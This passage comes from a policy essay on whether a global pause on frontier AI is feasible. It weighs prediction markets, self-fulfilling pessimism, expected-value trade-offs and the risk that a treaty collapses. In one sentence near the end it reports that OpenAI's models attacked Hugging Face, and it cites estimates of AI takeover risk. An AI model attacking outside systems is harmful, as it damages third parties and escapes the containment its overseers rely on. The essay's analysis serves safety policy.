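Another market's odds can be compared with what happened, which is rare. ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* (2026) recorded odds of 10% on the exchange Kalshi on 3 June 2026. Eleven weeks later, Heath reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training. Kalshi defined a pause as stopping development or training on "any model" for safety reasons, and OpenAI's decision appears to fit. An earlier question, Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, required a company to stop all runs above a certain size by the end of 2025. Its odds were 12% in May of that year. The August 2026 pause might not have met this stricter definition, because Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reported that smaller training runs continued.

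Events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so a single surprise doesn't discredit a market. But a forecast of 50% would have given this event five times the probability that the market did, so the outcome favours anyone who made that forecast. People had bet only about $5,000 on the question in total, $4 of it in the previous day, so few had any reason to correct a bad price.

Even a well-run prediction market estimates the chance that a halt *will* happen, whereas scalar feasibility is the chance of a halt *if* an agent takes its best action. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. Conditional questions are hard to score because if the president never offers a treaty, for example, nobody learns how the offer would have gone.

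Conditional forecasts can also mislead even when they are accurate. Suppose a market gives a halt a 40% chance if the president offers China a treaty. Presidents are more likely to make that offer after a disaster, when China would also be frightened and more willing to agree. The 40% then applies to an offer made after a disaster, and an offer made tomorrow without one might have only a 5% chance of leading to a halt.

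### How people mislead themselves

People tend to treat present arrangements as fixed. Lawford-Smith quotes the philosopher Juha Räikkä's observation that people have always tended to dismiss new proposals as "impossible" or "utopian". She points out that someone living under slavery might have asked whether emancipation was feasible, and we now know that it was. Her example is a fair warning, but she chose it knowing how it turned out. In 1928 many of the world's governments signed a pact renouncing war, which some people correctly called utopian.

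A useful check on feasibility judgments is to look for existing arrangements that would sound absurd if someone proposed them today. International inspectors visit nuclear facilities in dozens of countries, including military rivals of the countries that pay for the inspections. A 2023 US executive order also required companies to report large AI training runs, until the next administration revoked it in January 2025. Ansari thinks the order showed that such reporting is administratively workable, although nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if companies tried to cheat.

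The same bias affects expectations about technology. Todd explains that his early forecasts were too low because he put them about halfway between the old rate of AI progress and the faster rate that began in 2024, and the faster rate continued. Someone who assumes that light regulation can continue because it is what we have now may be making a similar mistake.

Claims by interested parties pose a different problem. A company that says it cannot stop may only mean that it doesn't want to, but its testimony shouldn't be ignored, because it knows more than anyone else about its own costs and engineering. The history of CFCs suggests that it is better to ask what the company would do if the law changed for all its competitors at once. CFC manufacturers did lack substitutes in the 1970s, but partly because nobody had to find any.

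Advocates can be biased too. A campaigner who has spent years on a treaty can easily imagine governments signing it, and may count the successful precedents but forget failures such as the American offer of 1946. Opponents are just as prone to bias, since people who look forward to superintelligence have reason to welcome the conclusion that nobody can stop it. One warning sign is finding that the strategy you like best is also the most feasible and that the ones you dislike are all hopeless, which could be true but would be a lucky coincidence.

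### Judgments that make themselves true

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. His best-known example is a sound bank that fails because its customers hear a false rumour that it is about to fail and withdraw their money. PauseAI fears that something similar could happen to a pause.

Assume that a halt can't happen unless governments try for one. Then:

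P(halt) = P(governments try) × P(halt | they try)

Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 40% chance that officials try to bring about a halt and a 30% chance that an attempt would succeed, so the chance of a halt is 12%. An expert reports that a halt is "only 12% feasible". Officials read this and lose interest, and the chance that they try falls to 5%. The chance of a halt is now 1.5%. If no halt follows, the expert's estimate will seem to have been right, or perhaps even too high.

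But an attempt would still have had a 30% chance of working. The change in the governments' willingness changed the prediction but not how feasible a halt was for them. The expert mistakenly reported a prediction as if it described what governments could do. We can't detect this mistake from years without a halt, because nobody attempted one.

When agents depend on each other's cooperation, pessimism can also lower feasibility. In the game with the catastrophe cost set at 1, a government does better to pause only if it is at least 70% sure that its rival will. Suppose Washington is 80% sure that Beijing will pause, until a series of confidently pessimistic articles lowers this to 60%. If Beijing reads the same articles and comes to doubt Washington in the same way, racing looks better to both. A pause is then less feasible for each government separately, because the other's pessimism is a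 soft constraint on it, but a joint body with authority over both could still order one as easily as before.

People still shouldn't overstate a pause's chances. False optimism wastes effort, and governments that expect an agreement to hold by itself may not pay for inspectors. It is better to warn people of a danger while making clear that they can do something about it. Kennedy did this in 1963 when he said that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers "unless we are successful". His forecast turned out wrong partly because governments acted on the fear behind it.

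### A checklist

Anyone judging feasibility can guard against most of these errors by writing down answers to seven questions. The answers below are only examples.

| Question | Example |
|---|---|
| Who would act, to achieve what, and by when? | The US president, to bring about a one-year global halt that begins before the end of 2028 |
| Which facts am I holding fixed? | Today's leaders and chips, but not their opinions or the law |
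| If the agent seriously tried its best plan, how likely is success? | 6% |
| How likely is the agent to try? | 5% |
| Which precedents or forecasts count against my answer? | Governments limited nuclear proliferation better than Kennedy feared |
| Who benefits if people believe my answer? | Companies that want to keep building |
| What observation would change my answer, and by how much? | If the president offers China joint trials of inspections: 15% if China accepts, 2% if it refuses |

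The estimates in the last row have to be consistent with the 6% in the third. If China has a 30% chance of accepting the trials, the weighted average of the two later estimates is 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 2% = 5.9%, or about 6%. Someone who says 6% but expects to raise the estimate whatever China does should raise it now. If they can't name any observation that would change their estimate, they probably didn't base it on evidence.

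## Choosing a strategy when feasibility is low or uncertain

A president who accepts the 6% estimate for a one-year global halt still has to decide whether to try for one. If the figure were zero, the decision would be easy, because Gilabert holds that a supposed duty has no force when a hard constraint makes it impossible to fulfil. Since the figure is low but above zero, the president also has to consider how much good a halt would do, what else he could do with the same effort, and what would happen if he failed.

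Gilabert gives the example of strikers who can demand a 20% pay rise, which they probably won't get, or a 10% rise, which they probably will. They should settle for 10% if they are desperately poor, but can risk demanding 20% if they are managing reasonably well. Although the odds are the same in both cases, failure would hurt the poor strikers more.

You can have a duty to try something even if it will very probably fail. Gilabert imagines a psychopath who will kill your son unless you pick the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack on your first try. Your chance is only one in 52, but you should obviously pick a card. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone may think the same about attempting a pause. But the attempt uses up money and goodwill that could have gone to something else, and it may leave the world worse off, whereas you lose nothing by picking a card and have no other way to save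 your son.

### Usefulness against the chance of adoption

Companies are usually less likely to accept AI safety proposals that would achieve more. Under a strict standard, outside auditors might examine a company every quarter, and the company could start a large training run only after giving strong evidence of safety. Under a loose standard, the company would audit itself and report whatever its staff considered dangerous. Companies would much prefer the loose standard, but it would prevent much less harm.

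There are exceptions to this trade-off. Better security against hackers benefits both the public and the company. A clear demonstration that a strict rule would work can make people more willing to accept it. Legislators care less than companies do about how hard a rule is to follow, so the trade-off is milder for laws than for voluntary standards. But a weak standard can be a harmful first step, because a government that has just spent months agreeing on one may be unwilling to work on another.

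Multiplying the chance of adoption by the benefit leaves out the harm that a failed attempt can do. Including it gives:

Expected reduction in risk = a × r − (1 − a) × h

Here a is the chance that governments adopt the strategy if its supporters try, r is how many percentage points adoption would lower the chance of a catastrophe by, and h is how many points a failed attempt would raise it by. The figures below are invented.

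| Strategy | Chance of adoption | Reduction if adopted | Harm if the attempt fails | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory outside testing | 60% | 3 points | 0 | 1.8 points |
| Global pause | 10% | 30 points | 0.5 points | 2.6 points |
| Global pause, if failure does more harm | 10% | 30 points | 2 points | 1.2 points |
| Global pause, if adoption is less likely | 7% | 30 points | 0.5 points | 1.6 points |

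With the first set of figures, the pause is the better choice even though it is a sixth as likely to happen as testing. Testing becomes the better choice if the harm of a failed attempt rises from 0.5 to 2 points, or if the pause's chance of adoption falls from 10% to 7%. Nobody can estimate that chance precisely enough to tell 10% from 7%, as the wide range of odds given for a US–China treaty shows.

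When people can't assign probabilities and the stakes are extremely high, Gilabert suggests choosing the path whose worst outcome is least bad. That rule helps little here, because both strategies could end in human extinction. His other suggestion, to treat ignorance as a soft constraint and do research to reduce it, is more promising.

Few people have to choose between whole strategies. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith says that the question is the expected value of marginal effort, not the overall chance of success. If a foundation's money would raise the chance of a pause from 10% to 10.1%, it would reduce the risk by about 0.03 percentage points. If the same money would raise the chance of compulsory testing from 60% to 62%, it would reduce the risk by 0.06 percentage points. In that case, the foundation should fund the effort to make testing compulsory,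 even if a pause is the better strategy for a president.

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% if there is a great deal of political will to prevent one and 75% if there is almost no dedicated effort. But he thinks most work should go into plans for situations in between, such as one where a small team inside an AI company has limited computing power to spend on safety.

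Even a successful pause delays whatever good a safe superintelligence would do. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith uses 0.1% as a rough yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics. If safe superintelligence would end both dangers, another year's pause is worthwhile for people now alive only if it reduces the risk from AI by more than about 0.75 percentage points. For humanity as a whole, including future generations, a reduction of more than about 0.1 points is enough.

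Much therefore depends on how quickly safety research advances. If, for illustration, the risk starts at 20% and research removes a fifth of what remains each year, the first year of a pause cuts the risk by 4 percentage points and the ninth by only 0.7. With these figures, people now alive should want the pause to end after eight years, while humanity as a whole would benefit from continuing it for 17. Nick Bostrom, counting only people now alive, has argued for a few years at most. Carlsmith gives more weight to future generations and would accept a longer pause, but he criticises campaigners who would continue one until there was something like a formal proof of safety. A thirty-year halt may be worth less than a ten-year one, and is harder to maintain.

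### Starting a pause that may collapse

Celeste, the party leader in Gilabert's example of the alliance, must also decide whether to stay on as leader or hand over to Delia, who shares her ideals but has less talent. At her best, Celeste would do more for social justice than Delia. But she has been in power for a long time, and she has good reason to fear that she would become corrupt and do less than Delia.

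Philosophers discuss such cases in the debate between actualism and possibilism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) uses the example of an invitation to an ex-partner's wedding. It would be best to accept and be pleasant, and second best to decline. But if you accept, you will freely choose to get drunk and ruin the day for everyone. Possibilists say you should accept because you are able to behave, while actualists say you should decline because you would not.

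Some views fall between actualism and possibilism. Cohen and Timmerman, in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, also examine securitism, the view that, roughly, people should do the best they can make sure of now. Timmerman defends a hybrid view with a separate, practical "ought", by which someone sometimes ought to do a wrong thing now to keep herself from doing something worse later. *Probabilism* offers a solution for people who believe that free choices aren't settled in advance. That suits governments, since nobody knows for certain whether a government will keep its word.

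According to PhilPapers' *Actualism and possibilism in ethics*, in these cases doing the thing well would be best, not doing it would be second best, and doing it badly would be worst, but the person would actually do it badly if they took it on. A pause fits this pattern if a collapsed pause is worse than none and governments would let it collapse.

The best evidence on the first question is a dispute over *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction, though "plausible enough to aim for". In it, the United States and China agree to what Axios' *First look* (2026) calls a "verified slowdown". From about 2030 they hold back software improvements but keep adding chips, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

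Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares the growing stock of chips to fuel piled up near a fire. The world would have about 100 times as much computing power by 2033 and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make runaway AI self-improvement about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, a process that would otherwise take a year would take about two weeks (5² = 25 times as fast), and if it collapsed in 2040, less than a day (5⁴ = 625 times as fast).

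A pause that collapses can be much worse than no pause, because it can lead to a faster race. How much worse depends on the danger without a pause. Forethought points out that someone who puts the risk of extinction at 99% has little to lose from a faster race, whereas someone who puts it at 10% has a lot to lose. The damage also depends on the pause's design. The MIRI draft treaty restricts new chips as well as research, so if it collapsed, developers would have fewer chips to race with.

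The second question is whether governments would keep the pause going. *AI 2040* relies on the threat of retaliation. American data centres would be in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and Chinese ones would be in Canada, where the United States could do the same. Forethought doubts that either government would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or it could join the race. Retaliating would cut China's computing power from about half of America's to about a tenth, which would probably hurt its chances of winning the race. Forethought also notes that presidents change and public support may fade.

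Actualists and possibilists disagree only about how to treat an agent's own future failings. If the American government expects China to cheat, it should take that into account on both views, because China's behaviour is part of the circumstances. The same goes for a president who expects a successor to abandon the pause, since the successor is a different person. The wedding puzzle arises only if we treat the United States as a single agent across several presidencies. Even then, it seems reckless to start a pause on the assumption that every later president will behave as well as they could. Voters choosing a policy should also be actualists about their governments, and take into account how those governments are likely to behave.

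Doubt about follow-through doesn't always rule out a pause. If a pause that lasts its full term takes 30 points off the risk and one that collapses adds 10, starting is worthwhile when the chance of keeping it up is above 25%. If a collapse adds 30 points, the chance has to be above 50%. (These figures are also invented.)

Governments can also improve a strategy's odds of success before they start it. Gilabert says that even if Celeste should step down, she could look for help resisting corruption and change her party's rules to make it less tempting. Similarly, a government could pass laws that make leaving a pause slow and expensive.

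Another option is to choose a pause that would be worthwhile even if it later collapsed. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of *AI 2040*, expects any deal to break down eventually. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he notes that the START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. He concludes that governments should get what they want from an AI deal within a decade or two. A plan that needs a deal to last only ten years can still succeed if the deal collapses afterwards, provided that the chips and methods built up in the meantime don't make the collapse too dangerous.

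### Whether a distant ideal is a good guide

Wiens argues that if an ideal is infeasible, people who get closer to it may move further from the best outcome they could have had. On his view, a campaigner who wants a global pause would be mistaken to count every step towards one as progress. He relies on the economists' 1956 "theory of the second best". According to this theory, when people can't meet one of the conditions for the best outcome, meeting all the others isn't necessarily the next best thing.

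He uses a rule of strict material equality to show how much circumstances matter. The rule does society little harm if people work hard without extra pay, but if they work hard only for extra pay, it leaves everyone with less to share.

A one-sided pause is a good test of his argument. It resembles a global pause more than an unrestricted race does, since one country has stopped. In Roussel and colleagues' game, when neither state leads and the harm from a catastrophe is set at 1, a race between two states has a 15% chance of ending in disaster. If one stops, the other wins about 68% of the time, so the chance of disaster falls to about 10%. But the state that stopped is worse off than if it had raced.

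Carlsmith's example gives a different result because the home country is a little safer than its rival. If both rush and each is equally likely to win, the risk of extinction is 55%, but it rises to 60% if the home country drops out. So whether a one-sided pause makes the world safer depends partly on whether the country that stops was the more careful one. Wiens's warning is sound here, but it doesn't apply to every one-sided pause. A country that is well ahead can pause for as long as its lead lasts without falling behind, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead".

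Gilabert has a reply, aimed mainly at the economist Amartya Sen. Sen observed that someone who prefers red wine to white may like either better than a mixture of the two, even though the mixture looks more like red than white does. Gilabert answers that we need to know why the ideal is good before we can say what is close to it. A wine drinker may care about taste and not colour. Similarly, a global pause is good because it stops anyone from building a superintelligence that people can't control, and the number of countries taking part matters only as a means to that. We should therefore judge a one-sided pause by how it affects the risk of someone building such a system.

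He also argues that people who ignore ideals can miss the steps that lead to them, as Celeste might if she joined the alliance for the sake of modest reforms. For AI, a law requiring companies to get approval before releasing a model might be the better step in itself, since it would prevent some harm immediately. A chip registry with trial inspections would prevent less harm, but only the registry would bring a pause closer. If Congress will pass only one of them, the choice depends on how likely the registry is to lead to a pause.

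Wiens would rather start from a present failure, work out its causes, and choose a remedy that seems likely to leave further improvement possible. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, for instance, someone using this approach would recommend better containment and monitoring. The approach has the advantage of relying on known facts, but it could leave people stuck with a modest improvement and no way to reach a larger one. Wiens admits this, but replies that people with ideals can't see far enough ahead to avoid it either.

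Wiens's method relies on diagnosing failures, which looks risky when a catastrophe could leave no one alive to diagnose it. But Wiens counts a situation as a failure if people could feasibly have something better, so he could treat the AI race itself as the failure to fix, before a catastrophe happens.

The dispute matters less for a pause that might begin by 2028 than for an aligned sovereign. Wiens accepts that people may be able to judge limited reforms over the short or medium term. He thinks nobody can assess distant, revolutionary goals, and a sovereign that governs for centuries is one. Even for a pause, his warning is a reason to check whether each step would be worth taking if the next one never came. Scher and colleagues treat their treaty as an end goal to reach in stages, and the early stages pass this test fairly well, because two governments that track chips and warn each other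 before large training runs are probably safer even if they never agree on a halt.

### Spreading limited effort

Strategies compete for the same researchers, donors and political attention. They can also undermine each other directly. A government that announces a crash programme to beat China will find it harder to persuade China that it wants a treaty.

Carlsmith disagrees with those supporters of a ban who conclude that people worried about AI should work on nothing else. He sees many plausible futures, with and without a pause, in which alignment research makes a real difference. He accepts that concentrating on a ban would make more sense for someone highly confident that humanity can survive only through a ban lasting decades.

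*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* criticises plans that fail if any one of their assumptions is false, and lists eight such assumptions in Google's April 2025 safety plan. If each had an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all eight were true would be 43%. With two independent plans of that quality, the chance that at least one would work would be about 68%. The gain would be smaller in practice because real plans tend to fail together, but it is still a reason not to rely on a single plan.

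The safest investments are steps that help under several strategies:

| Step | What it helps | What it could hinder |
|---|---|---|
| Research on verification | A pause, a slowdown, and deterrence, since rivals could see each other's projects | A national lead that depends on secrecy |
| Alignment research | Every strategy, including the end of a pause | A pause, if it tempts governments to resume too soon |
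| Outside evaluators in AI companies | A slowdown, light regulation, and later inspections under a pause | Little, if they guard secrets well |
| Protecting models from theft | A national lead, a slowdown and a pause | Deterrence, if rivals can no longer see or sabotage projects |
| Releasing the most capable models openly | Light regulation that relies on wide access for defence | A pause or a slowdown, because nobody can recall the models |
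| A race for a national lead | A government that intends to impose its own rules | A treaty, because it gives rivals a reason to race |

Verification research is probably the best of these for anyone unsure which strategy will prevail. Alexander estimates that the technology for monitoring data centres under *AI 2040* is one or two years from being ready, and he has recommended grants for organisations working on it. Ansari's estimate for the most secure hardware is longer, but on either estimate, a government that starts the research only once it wants a pause will have to wait before it can verify one. Carlsmith calls this kind of preparation "building the brakes". The research doesn't commit anyone to a pause, and even someone who thinks one is unnecessary today might want the brakes in case the evidence changes.

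Forethought applies similar reasoning to the order of steps. Governments could slow AI by freezing the number of chips and letting software improve gradually or, as in *AI 2040*, by freezing software and adding chips. Forethought isn't sure which is safer. More chips could let companies run systems whose reasoning people can read, while better software is easier for secret projects to steal. But a government that limits chips first can build more later, whereas one that builds them first would have to persuade their owners to let it destroy very valuable data centres. Forethought therefore recommends limiting chips first.

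Under the same test, two parts of *AI 2040* are in tension. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists four principles behind the plan. One is to make progress reversible by destroying the new chips if the deal fails. Another is to publish how frontier developers train their models, which would help safety researchers and make cheating easier to spot. But publication can't be undone. If the deal failed after ten years, every country would keep what it had learned about training. It would be safer to start by showing the methods only to inspectors and safety researchers, under strict confidentiality, since governments could still publish them later.
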